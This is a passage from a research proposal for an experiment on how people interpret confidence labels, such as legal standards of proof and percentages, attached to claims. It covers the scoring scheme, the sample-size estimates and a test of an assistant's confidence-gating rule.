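| "Clear and convincing (75–90%)" | Whether a number corrects misreadings |
| "75–90%" | Whether the name adds anything to the number |
| "Fairly sure" | Whether legal names work better than plain English |
| Legal names assigned at random | Whether people follow a label that carries no information |

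Participants would estimate the chance that each claim was true and then decide whether to rely on it. If they relied on it, they would gain 1 point if it was true and lose L points if it wasn't. The researchers would vary L and tell participants its value. They would also let participants look up a claim for a small fee, to see whether labels discourage checking.

Misreadings would then affect the scores. Suppose L is 3 and equal numbers of claims are 60%, 80% and 95% likely to be true. Someone who understands the labels relies only on the 80% and 95% claims and averages 0.33 points per claim. Someone who takes "preponderance" to mean 77%, the Illinois jurors' average for a civil verdict, also relies on the 60% claims and averages 0.13.

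The experiment would need to be large because people interpret the same words so differently. Wintle and colleagues found that people's estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 250 people per version to detect a five-point difference between two versions four times out of five. Testing six versions in two countries, such as the United States and England, would require about 3,000 people.

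Gating needs a separate test because its users never see a label. Researchers could show people flat statements about quiz dates and medicines from an assistant that follows the gating rule, and ask how sure they think the assistant was of each. The scheme works as intended only if people realise that the statements about medicines had to meet a higher standard.
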